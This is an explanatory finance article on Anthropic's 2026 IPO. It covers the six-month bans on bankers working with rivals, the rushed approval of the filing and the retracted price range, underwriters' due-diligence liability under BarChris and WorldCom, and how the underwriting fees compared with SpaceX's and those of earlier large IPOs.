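Anthropic also asked some senior officers at its banks to sign legal documents that would keep core members of their deal teams from working with rival companies for six months after the listing. Wang and Vinn write that these rivals included OpenAI, Cursor, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

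The full list may be longer, since Reuters uses the word "including" before the four names. Reuters does not name SpaceX or Google, although both develop models that compete with Claude. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so Anthropic seems to have interpreted "rival" broadly.

### What the documents covered

The officers who signed were not necessarily the people who would be barred from working with rivals. A bank's head of technology banking, for example, might sign for a team, and the restriction would then apply to that team's core members. Reuters does not define "core", but it presumably means the bankers who saw confidential drafts and forecasts. Everyone else at the bank could still work for OpenAI. This is individual exclusivity, which restricts particular bankers rather than the whole bank.

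It is less clear what counted as working with a rival. On a narrow reading, the ban barred only formal assignments, such as an IPO or a merger. But one banker who refused to sign said signing meant promising not to actively cover or engage with Anthropic's peers. Bankers "cover" a company by keeping in touch with its executives and bringing them ideas, often for years before any deal. If that banker's account is accurate, a restricted banker could not even have pitched to Hugging Face for a future IPO.

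Some press accounts confused the request with other kinds of restriction. Reuters used the word "non-competes" in a subheading, which usually refers to an employee's promise not to join a competitor. The Korean news site Newsway reported that Anthropic had demanded a pledge that some senior staff would not take jobs at competitors (김, 2026, *월가 은행들까지 '당황'했다···남매가 만든 앤트로픽 IPO '기이한 조건'*). Nothing in the Reuters account concerns changing employers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic kept IPO bankers off OpenAI work for six months, Reuters reports*, described the restriction correctly, but the headline goes too far, because Anthropic asked for the promise and at least one banker refused to give it.

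| Arrangement | Whom it restricts | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's request | Core deal staff at some banks | Working with Anthropic's rivals for six months |
| Employment non-compete | An employee who leaves | Joining a competitor of the old employer |
| Whole-bank exclusivity | Every banker at the bank | Working for the client's rivals |
| Information barrier | Staff who serve different clients | Passing one client's secrets to colleagues serving another |
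| Shareholder lock-up | Existing shareholders | Selling shares, usually for about 180 days after an IPO |

A lock-up often lasts about as long as Anthropic's ban, but it is meant to stop a rush of selling from pushing down the share price. Information barriers are much closer to what Anthropic wanted. American law requires securities firms to have written procedures against the misuse of confidential information. Banks comply by separating their teams, limiting access to files and having compliance staff monitor contact between the teams.

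Anthropic's ban dealt with the risk that someone would finish one deal and use what they remembered on the next. A barrier can keep information from passing between two people, but it can't prevent one person from reusing what they already know.

### How banks picked a side in earlier IPOs

In the past, when two rivals went public at around the same time, the large banks usually worked for one or the other. For example, when the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft both listed in the spring of 2019, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs led Uber's IPO, while JPMorgan, Credit Suisse and Jefferies led Lyft's.

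Accounts differ on who made that choice. City AM's *Lyft onboards JP Morgan, Credit Suisse and Jefferies to lead its IPO* cites a Reuters source who said Morgan Stanley and Goldman were out of the running because of their ties to Uber. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan In Talks To Lead Lyft's IPO* reports that CNBC's sources said the two banks had decided not to pursue Lyft. Either way, the choice applied to whole banks, and individual bankers didn't have to promise anything.

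Uber's and Lyft's deals were smaller than Anthropic's but had more underwriters, although Wang and Vinn write that banks could pick a side partly because these deals were smaller and needed fewer banks. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, while Uber had 29, according to Business Insider, and Lyft also had 29, all listed in Zaleski (2019), *Here Are the 20 Banks Lined Up to Get Share of Fees*.

Business Insider counted 11 banks that worked on both deals, but comparing the two lists gives 12, because the article missed Evercore. Most were small firms, and the highest-ranked was RBC. People familiar with the process told Business Insider that "strict rules" barred some banks from working on both, so exclusivity seems to have mattered mainly for the large banks.

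In 2019 there were enough large banks for Uber and Lyft to divide between them. Anthropic hired the main banks from both sides. Of the ten banks in its top two tiers, six had worked only for Uber (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays, BofA and Deutsche Bank), three had worked only for Lyft (JPMorgan, UBS and Wells Fargo), and RBC had worked for both. Uber raised $8.1 billion, and Anthropic raised ten times as much before the greenshoe.

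The property websites Zillow and Trulia fit the Reuters explanation better. Zillow raised about $80 million in 2011 with Citigroup as its only bookrunner, according to the law firm Fenwick. Trulia raised $117.3 million in September 2012 with five underwriters, led by JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, according to Goodwin (2012). The IPOs were also more than a year apart, which made it easier to keep them separate.

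Turning down one of these deals cost a bank little. At the usual 7% fee for IPOs of that size, Trulia's five banks would have shared about $8 million. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned $113 million from Anthropic and could reasonably expect a similar sum from OpenAI, so both would have strongly resisted giving up one client for the other.

Anthropic was also late to ask. According to press reports on 20 May, noted in PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO*, the two banks were already working on OpenAI's draft prospectus. News that Anthropic had picked them broke almost two weeks later. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) names the same two banks on OpenAI's June filing, and The Next Web has also named Citigroup and JPMorgan. OpenAI has not published its own list.

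To get exclusivity from whole banks, Anthropic would have had to either persuade its lead banks to drop OpenAI or go without those banks. Some of Reuters' sources said Anthropic tried to bind individual bankers instead because it needed a broad syndicate to raise so much money.

### Research on sharing a bank with a rival

Companies worried about sharing banks with competitors long before the AI boom. In 1987 Citicorp asked its investment bank, First Boston, to leave the underwriting syndicate of a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover. First Boston denied that it had a conflict of interest. The chief executive of another company warned a banker pitching for business that anyone who talked to competitors was "no longer welcome".

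The economists John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist collected these stories for a study of how common such reluctance is and what causes it. The study, *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 2010. The detailed figures below come from its 2008 working paper version.

The study examined 12,016 share and bond offerings by 3,353 American companies between 1975 and 2003, concentrating on the ten largest firms in each industry. In any year, rarely more than 5% to 10% of underwriters had two or more share-issuing clients among the largest companies in the same industry.

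Fear of leaks is one possible reason. A bank might also lack the staff to serve two similar clients well, or face a conflict of interest if one tried to take over the other. Those problems can arise between any two companies in an industry, but a leak does serious damage only if the companies compete for customers. Asker and Ljungqvist used this difference to distinguish between the explanations.

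The economists began with bank mergers, which sometimes left a company sharing a bank with a rival through no choice of its own. In 18 cases, a company's bank merged with the bank of one of the three largest firms in its industry, and 17 of the 18 companies chose a different lead bank for their next share offering. After mergers that created no such overlap, 63% switched, and about half switched when there had been no merger. The sample is small, but the gap remained about 31 percentage points after they controlled for the bank's reputation, the strength of its relationship with the company and other factors.

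They then looked at industries that the government had opened to competition, such as airlines, trucking and electricity. Before deregulation, companies issuing shares showed no clear reluctance to hire a bank that served another large firm in the industry. Afterwards, a bank was about a third less likely to lead an offering if it had one of the issuer's three largest rivals as a client. This is the best evidence that fear of leaks was the cause, but it rests on only 126 share offerings, and the change narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For bonds, the change was not significant.

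The result most relevant to Anthropic concerns banks that had recently lost a client and still knew a lot about it, but no longer had much reason to pass secrets to it. A bank that used to serve one of a company's main rivals was often 42% to 132% more likely to win that company's business, depending on how the economists defined a lost client. A company issuing shares was about 55% less likely to pick a bank that posed a risk of leaks than one that did not.

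Former advisers appeal to a company's rivals partly because they know the industry, and the study could not separate this general knowledge from inside knowledge of the company. Still, the result suggests that a banker who had just worked on Anthropic's IPO would be especially attractive to OpenAI.

Companies also pay higher fees when they avoid sharing banks with rivals. Asker and Ljungqvist found that underwriting fees on share offerings rose by 52 to 91 basis points after deregulation, which they attribute to companies having fewer banks they were willing to use. The published article adds that the wish to avoid sharing a bank substantially affected how much companies invested.

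The study measures how companies behaved, not how often banks leaked. Its data end in 2003, and by then large companies had begun to spread their business across several banks. Because it tracks lead banks rather than individual bankers, it can't show whether restricting a few people protects a client as well as keeping the whole bank away from the client's rivals.

### How the ban overlaps with OpenAI's IPO

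Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so a six-month ban would end on about 19 May 2027. The ban's effect on OpenAI depends on when OpenAI goes public.

OpenAI was far more relaxed about secrecy than Anthropic. On 8 June 2026, it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. It said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to get out, and that going public "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

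OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees on 19 August that the company would be public in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026 (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 8 December that 2027 was still the most likely time for the listing.

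None of them has named a month. OpenAI could list early because it needs cash, or wait because its growth is slow. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*, cites reports that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, 80% more than planned, and that its revenue had been roughly flat for two months.

The ban came too late to affect OpenAI's choice of lead banks, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on its prospectus by May. OpenAI may not have chosen its more junior banks yet. Under the broad reading of the ban, restricted bankers could not pitch for those roles before 19 May, but their colleagues could.

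Drafting of the prospectus also began before the ban, but a prospectus needs work until the offering. For example, if OpenAI lists after mid-February, it will need audited accounts for 2026. For any listing in the first half of 2027, most of this work would fall within the ban.

Anthropic's timetable is a rough guide to the final stages. It began its roadshow 15 days after its public filing, and its shares started trading nine days later. The table applies these intervals to three hypothetical dates for OpenAI.

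| First day of trading | Public S-1 | Start of roadshow | Work that falls within the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027 | 8 February | 23 February | Redrafting, public filing, roadshow and pricing |
| 10 June 2027 | 17 May | 1 June | Redrafting and public filing |
| 16 September 2027 | 23 August | 7 September | Redrafting until 19 May |

With these intervals, the roadshow would begin during the ban only if OpenAI listed by 28 May. But the ban could still keep a banker off a later deal. In the June example, a banker from Anthropic's team could legally join OpenAI's roadshow, but by then other bankers would have drafted the prospectus, questioned management and got to know the company. A bank would have little reason to change its team. In the September example, a restricted banker would have three months to catch up before the public filing.

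Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could keep working for OpenAI in every case, as long as they used different people than they did for Anthropic. The banks probably had separate teams already, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing drafts with them in the same weeks.

### What a banker cannot unlearn

A banker who worked on Anthropic's IPO might know its revenue forecast for 2028, what it pays for computing power, and which investors had doubts about the price. All of this would help OpenAI plan its own offering, and even an honest banker could use it without meaning to. A banker who warned OpenAI that investors would ask about the cost of computing contracts might not know whether that advice came from general experience or from Anthropic's private meetings. Keeping the banker off OpenAI's deal avoids this problem.

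Six months is a reasonable length for such a ban. As a newly public company, Anthropic must publish its annual report by the end of March 2027 and its first-quarter results by mid-May, so when the ban ends, investors will know most of the recent financial results that the bankers saw early. Anthropic's long-range forecasts and supplier negotiations may stay sensitive for longer.

The restriction threatened bankers' pay and standing, which depend on the deals they complete. Few deals are likely to be as large as OpenAI's IPO. Banks also have a limited number of senior specialists in AI companies. Because Anthropic had told some banks to use only senior people, the ban would have applied to the bankers rivals were most likely to want. The banker who refused to sign told Wang and Vinn that it was hard to find people who could make such a promise, especially since several of Anthropic's peers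 were planning their own share sales.

The ban also limits rivals' choice of advisers, although they never agreed to it. Any large bank will assemble a strong team for OpenAI because the fees are so high. A smaller company such as Hugging Face may depend more on one banker who knows its business, and it could lose that banker's help for six months.

The ban also appears to protect only Anthropic's secrets. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Anthropic turned away bankers who had already worked on OpenAI's draft, although they would have known OpenAI's secrets.

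Even so, restricting individual bankers is milder than restricting whole banks. OpenAI can still hire any bank on Wall Street, so the ban should not push up fees in the way Asker and Ljungqvist describe. The ban's apparent breadth is the hardest part to justify. Anthropic could have barred the banks' core staff from working on a rival's share sales and fundraising for six months, which would have covered the main risk. Forbidding ordinary contact with a long list of companies adds little protection and makes the agreement much harder for a banker to sign.

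### Penalties and enforcement

Nobody has reported how many officers signed, how many refused, or whether any bank lost its place on the deal because an officer refused. The banker who declined may have stayed on Anthropic's team, or another officer at the same bank may have signed instead. It is also unclear whether the documents set a penalty, how Anthropic would detect a breach, and whether a restricted banker who moved to another bank would still have to comply.

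There appears to be no published legal commentary on the clause. If an officer signed on behalf of a bank, Anthropic would normally have to sue the bank and prove that the breach caused a loss. A loss would be hard to prove if the harm was that a competitor received slightly better advice. Anthropic could instead ask a court to order the banker off the rival's deal, but much of the six months might pass before the court decided. The risk of losing work on Anthropic's next share or bond sale probably deters the banks more than the threat of a lawsuit.

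A rival could challenge the ban under competition law. American courts usually judge exclusive contracts by how much of a market they close to competitors and for how long. A six-month limit on a few people at each bank closes very little of the market.

The promise might be easier to challenge in court if bankers had to sign it personally. California, where Anthropic is based, voids most contracts that stop people from practising their profession. New York courts are more willing to enforce such a restriction if they find it reasonable, and Wall Street banks generally prefer New York law for their contracts. It is unknown which state's law applies to the promise.

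## Late information and rushed approval of the filing

Anthropic's bankers also complained to Wang and Vinn about a rushed timetable, including late financial projections and hurried approvals. The only detailed example is from one night in November. Reuters doesn't say how late the projections were or which other documents the banks had to approve in a hurry, but the filing dates give some idea of the timetable.

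### A delayed start and a fast finish

The offering fell behind schedule before it sped up. Bankers had tentatively planned the public filing for an earlier week, but it slipped to late September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections*. Marketing would then start in mid-October at the earliest, with the listing shortly before the elections on 3 November. Anthropic was waiting for a $15 billion credit facility before it filed. It missed these dates too, filing on 26 October and beginning its roadshow a week after the elections.

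After that, the banks had a new version of the filing to check about once a week until pricing on 18 November. The 2 November amendment probably took the most checking because it added third-quarter results. The quarter ended on 30 September, so Anthropic's accountants and the banks had a total of 33 days to produce and check the figures. Earlier delays had given the banks more time with the confidential draft, but the third-quarter results did not exist then.

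### What banks use projections for

Projections are a company's own forecasts of its revenue, costs and cash. Banks need them to value the company. Wang's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* reported in August that bankers and investors were valuing Anthropic at a multiple of its future revenue. They were looking as far ahead as 2028, further than usual, because Anthropic was growing fast and still spending heavily. To choose a multiple, they looked at listed companies such as Palantir, Cloudflare and SpaceX.

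A small change in such a forecast can greatly affect the value of a share. The November filing implied about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). At $74, the middle of the range, those shares were worth $968 billion, or about five times the 2028 revenue forecast. If Anthropic cut the forecast by 10% and investors kept to the same multiple, the company would be worth $97 billion less, ignoring cash and debt. That is $7.40 a share, almost the full $8 width of the price range.

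Banks also need projections for due diligence, because a prospectus has to discuss whether the company can pay its bills, and a bank can't judge that without seeing how much money the company expects to make. Anthropic's 2 November amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, of which $213.8 billion was subject to cancellation rights or to conditions in related agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) and a related item on the same page. The remaining $681.6 billion is about three and a half times the revenue Anthropic expected in 2028.

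Companies nevertheless leave detailed projections out of an IPO prospectus. The SEC allows forecasts there but doesn't require them. A 1995 law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it doesn't cover IPOs. If Anthropic had printed its 2028 forecast and then missed it, investors could have sued both the company and its banks. Printing the forecast would also have shown competitors how fast Anthropic planned to grow.

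Large investors usually get some of this information indirectly. The company holds an "analyst day" to brief the banks' research analysts, who work separately from the bankers on the deal. The analysts build their own forecasts and discuss them with funds that might buy shares. If the company's projections arrive late, the analysts have less time to do this before orders open. Individual investors have only the prospectus and the roadshow video.

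At least some of Anthropic's banks had forecasts well before November, since Wang's sources described bankers using them in August. The delays may have affected later updates or banks lower in the syndicate. Updates would have mattered because Anthropic's business was changing quickly. Its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. A forecast from early summer could have been badly out of date by the time the banks had to recommend a price range.

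### The night of 9 November

Anthropic planned to file its price range and start marketing on Tuesday 10 November. Every bank in the syndicate had to approve the draft first.

On the night of the 9th, a law firm working on the deal emailed the banks a PDF about selling shares in Canada. Canadian provinces have their own securities rules, so a company selling shares there often prepares an extra document to go with its American prospectus. The PDF described a proposed sale of about 867 million shares at $70 to $80 each.

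A second email told the banks to disregard the PDF because it "contains incorrect price range and share information", according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report. The email promised an updated filing but did not say when it would arrive. By 10:30 p.m. in New York, EconoTimes had published an article about the mistake.

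The correct filing reached the banks at around 2 a.m. through NetRoadshow, the tracked document platform. Dina writes that they had several hours to approve it before it went to the SEC. Neither account gives the time of the filing, but the SEC's electronic system doesn't accept documents before 6 a.m., so the banks had at least four hours. If Anthropic filed before the stock market opened at 9:30, they had at most seven and a half hours.

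The table compares the two sets of terms. The totals include the co-founders' shares but not the greenshoe.

| | Retracted PDF | Filed on 10 November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 867 million | 825 million | 42 million |
| Price range | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 | $2 at the top |
| Total at the bottom of the range | $60.7 billion | $57.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Total at the midpoint | $65.0 billion | $61.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
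| Total at the top of the range | $69.4 billion | $64.4 billion | $5.0 billion |

At the top of the range, about two-thirds of the difference comes from the number of shares and one-third from the price. EconoTimes noted that the first reports of the second email mentioned only a problem with the price. The wording Faisal quotes covers both the price and the number of shares, and the filing changed both.

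Nobody has explained how the wrong figures got into the PDF. Reuters does not name the law firm or say whether it worked for Anthropic or for the banks. It is also unclear whether the mistake kept the banks waiting until 2 a.m. or whether they would have received the filing then anyway.

The filed terms did not change during the roadshow. On 18 November, The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) still listed them as 825 million shares at $70 to $78, although Anthropic was by then telling investors to expect a price at or above the high end of that range. Anthropic eventually sold more shares, at a higher price, than even the retracted PDF had proposed.

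### What courts have required of underwriters

The issuer, its top executives and most of its directors sign the registration statement. Underwriters do not sign it, but they are liable for it under Section 11 of the Securities Act, so the request for approval is a bank's last chance to object to a document it may have to defend in court.

Investors who sue don't have to show that a bank meant to deceive anyone, and the bank must prove that it investigated properly. The Act requires the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. Two cases from the federal court in Manhattan did much to establish what this due diligence defence means in practice.

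*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) concerned a builder of bowling alleys that sold bonds in May 1961 and went bankrupt in October 1962. Its prospectus overstated its orders and recent profits and hid that customers were behind on their payments. Eight banks, led by Drexel & Co., underwrote the bonds. Drexel asked the company's officers about several of these matters and received reassuring answers, but Drexel's lawyers did not check those answers against the company's main contracts and meeting minutes.

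The court ruled that this was not enough. Underwriters had to make "some reasonable attempt to verify the data submitted to them" and could not simply trust the company's officers or lawyers. The other seven banks had relied entirely on Drexel and the lawyers, and the court held them responsible for Drexel's failure.

Auslander, an outside director of BarChris, had joined its board about a month before the sale. He signed the signature pages for two amendments to the registration statement, each on a loose sheet with no document attached, and never saw the final version. The court held him liable for everything except the audited figures. He was a director rather than an underwriter, but a bank that approved a filing without reading it would have a similar problem.

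The WorldCom litigation involved much larger sums. WorldCom, a telephone company, sold almost $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001, with Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney and JPMorgan among the lead underwriters. In June 2002 the company admitted to a huge accounting fraud, in which it hid part of what it paid to use other companies' networks by recording those costs as investments.

The banks argued that they were entitled to trust WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In December 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to accept that defence without a trial, ruling that underwriters may rely on audited accounts only if there are no "red flags", signs that would make a reasonable person doubt the figures. WorldCom's network costs were noticeably lower, relative to its revenue, than those of AT&T and Sprint, and a jury could decide that the banks should have asked why.

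Cote also ruled that the banks could not treat WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures as the work of an expert, even though the auditor had sent them a "comfort letter" about the figures. They had to show that they had made a reasonable investigation of their own. The banks settled before a jury could decide whether they had. JPMorgan alone paid $2 billion, and WorldCom, which was bankrupt, could not cover its banks' losses as issuers normally agree to do.

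This part of the ruling matters for Anthropic's third-quarter results. Companies don't normally have quarterly results audited, so the banks probably had to investigate these figures more thoroughly than the annual accounts, and they had only a few weeks to do it.

### Whether a few hours was enough

Anthropic's October filing ran to 335 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 11 hours to read it. Four people could split it equally and finish in just under three hours, but none of them would have read the whole filing.

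However, banks normally check only the changes in a late draft, using a marked copy. Filling in the price range and number of shares also changes the figures for how much money the company will raise, how it will use the money and what percentage each large shareholder will own. Checking these is tedious but mostly arithmetic, and a prepared team can do it in four hours. That would be too little time if Anthropic had also rewritten its risk factors or changed its financial results, but no source reports whether it did.

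A bank's defence also depends on its whole investigation, not just the last night's review. Anthropic's lead banks had been on the deal since at least June. A court would ask whether they had compared the revenue figures with customer contracts, questioned the auditor and followed up on anything that looked odd. A short final review would do little harm to their defence if they had done this work, and another day with the draft would not have made up for failing to do it.

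The filing that arrived at 2 a.m. could still be changed, although Dina describes it as final. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, which was on 18 November, so a banker who spotted an error on the afternoon of the 10th still had eight days to have it corrected. Anthropic filed another amendment in that time. The banks could have had even a serious error corrected during the roadshow, although this would have been embarrassing because Anthropic would have had to tell investors who had already read the earlier version.

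The objection is stronger for banks in the middle of the syndicate. After BarChris, a junior bank's defence depends heavily on what the lead banks did, however long it has to read a draft. An SEC rule lets courts consider a bank's role in the offering and the information available to it, which may help a co-manager that saw little. A second-tier bank underwriting billions of dollars of shares would find it harder to argue that its role was minor. Some of those banks may also have had only four people to read the draft.

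Lack of time would be a weak defense in court. Cote noted in the WorldCom case that the SEC had refused to accept a weaker investigation because of competitive pressure or tight timing. A bank that needed more time was supposed to ask for it. Anthropic wanted every bank's approval, so any one of them could in principle have delayed the launch, but none is reported to have tried.

Missing the 10 November launch date would have pushed the launch to Thursday the 12th, because the SEC's filing system is closed on the 11th for Veterans Day. With a roadshow of the same length, the shares would then have started trading on Monday 23 November, in the week of Thanksgiving, when many investors are away. But no rule required Anthropic to launch on the 10th, which was the earliest date the SEC's 15-day rule allowed.

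Lawyers and bankers on ordinary IPOs often work through the night before a filing, partly because companies like to set the price range at the last moment, when they know most about the market. A 2 a.m. draft is therefore unremarkable in itself, though there are no good figures on how often banks receive drafts this late. It was more unusual that the banks received the wrong terms first and saw them in the press before the right ones arrived.

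The complaint about late projections is the more serious one. The banks could check a price range against a share count in a few hours, but they needed weeks to test a forecast that the whole valuation depended on. We can't tell whether the delay weakened any bank's investigation because we don't know which banks were waiting or for how long.

No source reports that an error in the filed prospectus reached investors. The wrong terms appeared in the news, but the banks had already been told to ignore them, and the correct terms were public before anyone could buy a share. Serious errors can take much longer to discover. WorldCom admitted its fraud 13 months after its last big bond sale, and BarChris went bankrupt 17 months after selling its bonds. Under Section 11, investors have a year to sue after they find an error, and in Anthropic's case the final deadline is in November 2029.

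## What the banks were paid

Anthropic's 22 underwriters earned $550 million for selling its shares. They kept $0.56122 of the $83 price on each of the 980 million base shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026), which takes its figures from the final prospectus. Anthropic paid $536.7 million of this, and the co-founders, who sold some of their own stock, paid the other $13.3 million. The banks received nothing for the 147 million greenshoe shares.

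### How the banks divided the fee

Each bank's fee can be estimated from the number of shares it agreed to buy, which gives $112.7 million each for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Chittum rounds this to $113 million and had a source confirm it. The other figures in the table are based on the assumption that the banks split the fee in proportion to the shares each agreed to buy.

| Bank | Share of the offering | Estimated fee |
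|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million |
| JPMorgan | 10% | $55 million |
| Citigroup | 10% | $55 million |
| Bank of America | 3% | $16.5 million |
| The other 17 banks together | 36% | $198 million, or $11.6 million each on average |

JPMorgan and Bank of America were both book-running managers, but JPMorgan earned more than three times as much. Even the smaller fees were generous for the staff involved. A bank that earned $11.6 million with a team of four took in $2.9 million per banker, before costs.

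*The Seven Percent Solution* (Chen and Ritter, 2000) describes the traditional way of splitting an IPO fee, in which part pays for managing the deal, part for underwriting it and the largest part for selling the shares. In the paper's example, the lead bank underwrites 32% of the shares but gets 66% of the money left after expenses, because it gets credit for most of the sales. Anthropic's lead banks don't seem to have gained in this way, since Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, put their combined share of the fee at about 41%, the same as their share of the stock. Reuters also reported that the banks learned their allocations only shortly before pricing.

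### The rate with and without the greenshoe

Anthropic and SpaceX paid almost the same percentage.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per base share | $0.56122 | $0.90 |
| Total fee | $550 million | $500 million |
| Base offering | $81.34 billion | $75.00 billion |
| Fee as a share of the base offering | 68 basis points | 67 basis points |
| Offering with the greenshoe | $93.54 billion | $86.25 billion |
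| Fee as a share of the whole offering | 59 basis points | 58 basis points |
| Extra fee if the greenshoe had paid the base rate | $82.5 million | $75.0 million |

The fee in Anthropic's prospectus covers only the public offering. Some reports compare it with the $107.3 billion total that includes the private placement, which would make the rate look like 51 basis points.

SpaceX later reported a higher figure in a quarterly report, $575 million for underwriting commissions and other offering costs combined, but didn't break down the total. The extra $75 million is exactly what the banks would have earned on the greenshoe shares at $0.90 each, so SpaceX may have paid commissions on those shares after all, though the combined figure isn't enough to confirm it.

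But SpaceX's prospectus said it would pay no commission on those shares. The extra money more likely went to lawyers, accountants, filing fees and similar costs. The SEC's registration fee alone would have been about $12 million, and SpaceX also had to prepare a separate prospectus for Australia. The match with the greenshoe figure is probably a coincidence, though the quarterly report isn't enough to confirm that. $500 million is the better figure for comparing what banks earned.

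### Why smaller companies pay 7%

Most companies pay a much higher percentage than Anthropic did. Banks usually charge 4% to 7%, and the average IPO raises less than $1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *史上最大IPO诞生，Anthropic给华尔街发了5.5亿红包* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting. At 7%, Anthropic's fee would have been $5.7 billion.

Chen and Ritter studied 3,203 American IPOs from 1985 to 1998. Among those that raised between $20 million and $80 million, the share paying exactly 7% rose from 26% in 1985–1987 to 91% in 1995–1998, while the average fee hardly changed. The uniform percentage was odd because much of the work of an IPO costs about the same whatever its size. If fees were based on costs, a company raising $80 million should have paid a lower percentage than one raising $20 million.

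The economists doubted that banks had secretly agreed on 7%, since too many people would have had to keep the secret. They preferred an explanation they called strategic pricing, in which each bank decides on its own not to undercut the others. For example, a bank that charged 5% instead of 7% on a $40 million IPO would earn $2 million, but its rivals might then cut their fees too, and banks would earn less on every later deal. Bankers told the economists that they did not want to turn IPOs into "a commodity business". Companies also put up with the fee because they cared more about a bank's prestige and its research analysts than about its price.

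Other economists have argued that the 7% fee is simply the result of competition. Evidence from Europe makes this harder to believe. Jenkinson and his co-authors at Oxford (2010) found that European fees were about three percentage points lower and had been falling. They estimated that American companies could have saved over $1 billion a year by paying European rates.

The 7% fee has lasted for smaller IPOs. According to Ritter's *IPO Statistics* (2025), the fee was exactly 7% in 94% of the 1,075 American IPOs between 2001 and 2024 that raised $30 million to $150 million in 2024 dollars. The average for IPOs of $1 billion or more was 4.4%.

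### How much of the low rate comes from size

Strategic pricing also explains why the percentage falls on very large deals. A bank might give up one $40 million IPO to protect its future fees, but it would not give up $5.7 billion. Some bank would offer to do the work for less, and the others would have to follow. A large issuer's size therefore gives it bargaining power, even if investors aren't especially excited about its shares.

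Earlier large IPOs help show how much more Anthropic got than its size alone would explain. The table leaves out greenshoe shares. Most of the older figures come from Ritter's data, which exclude foreign companies that list through depositary shares. Alibaba is one of those companies, so its rate comes from press reports at the time.

| IPO | Base offering | Fee rate | Approximate fee |
|---|---|---|---|
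| Visa (2008) | $17.9 billion | 2.8% | $501 million |
| General Motors (2010) | $15.8 billion | 0.75% | $119 million |
| Facebook (2012) | $16.0 billion | 1.1% | $176 million |
| Alibaba (2014) | $21.8 billion | 1.2% | $261 million |
| Uber (2019) | $8.1 billion | 1.3% | $105 million |
| SpaceX (2026) | $75.0 billion | 0.67% | $500 million |
| Anthropic (2026) | $81.3 billion | 0.68% | $550 million |

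Fee rates depend on more than the size of the offering. Visa and General Motors raised similar amounts, but Visa paid almost four times the rate. Visa sold its shares in March 2008, days after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, when banks had good reason to want more pay for taking risk. The main seller in the General Motors deal was the US Treasury, which had rescued the company and was a client no bank wanted to offend.

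A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's base rate was only slightly low for an offering of its size. Facebook raised about twice as much as Uber and paid a rate about 15% lower. Anthropic's base offering was five times the size of Facebook's. If the rate fell by 15% each time the size doubled, Anthropic would have paid about 0.75%, or $610 million. It paid $60 million less than that.

If Anthropic had also paid 0.75% on the greenshoe shares, the total would have been about $700 million, or $150 million more than it paid. Most of that difference comes from the greenshoe. The calculation relies on two older deals seven years apart, so it can't measure Anthropic's bargaining power precisely. General Motors had already paid 0.75% on a much smaller offering, so a 0.68% rate is not by itself a sign that AI companies have unusual power over banks.

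### The unpaid greenshoe

The free greenshoe is harder to explain by size. Chen and Ritter note that banks earn the same fee per share on greenshoe shares as on the rest of an IPO. Large companies have normally paid that fee too. For example, Chittum gives Visa's total fee as $550.2 million, about $49 million more than its base offering would have produced. The difference matches the fee on extra shares equal to about 10% of the offering.

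Chittum also wrote that Anthropic's fee could pass Visa's if the banks used the greenshoe. They used it but earned nothing more, so Anthropic's fee stayed about $200,000 below Visa's, before adjusting for 18 years of inflation.

SpaceX obtained this term first. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* included the no-commission note while the number of shares was still blank, and its *S-1/A#2* repeated it. Anthropic's October filing still included the usual discount, so the company may have won the term in the last few weeks before pricing. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would have had difficulty calling the request unreasonable, since they had accepted the same term from SpaceX five months earlier.

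Wang and Vinn quote Ritter as doubting that most companies could demand the same. An ordinary company has less to offer a bank. If it raises $100 million and pays 7%, a full greenshoe earns its banks about $1 million, and they have little reason to give that up when nearly every similar company pays it. Anthropic was offering the largest IPO fee of the year, and a bank that refused its terms would have had to explain to its managers why it had missed the deal.

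The term also made the banks take on more liability without more pay. The greenshoe added $12.2 billion of shares, and underwriters are liable for prospectus errors on those shares too. If the two lead banks took the same proportion of the greenshoe as of the base offering, each gave up about $17 million in fees.

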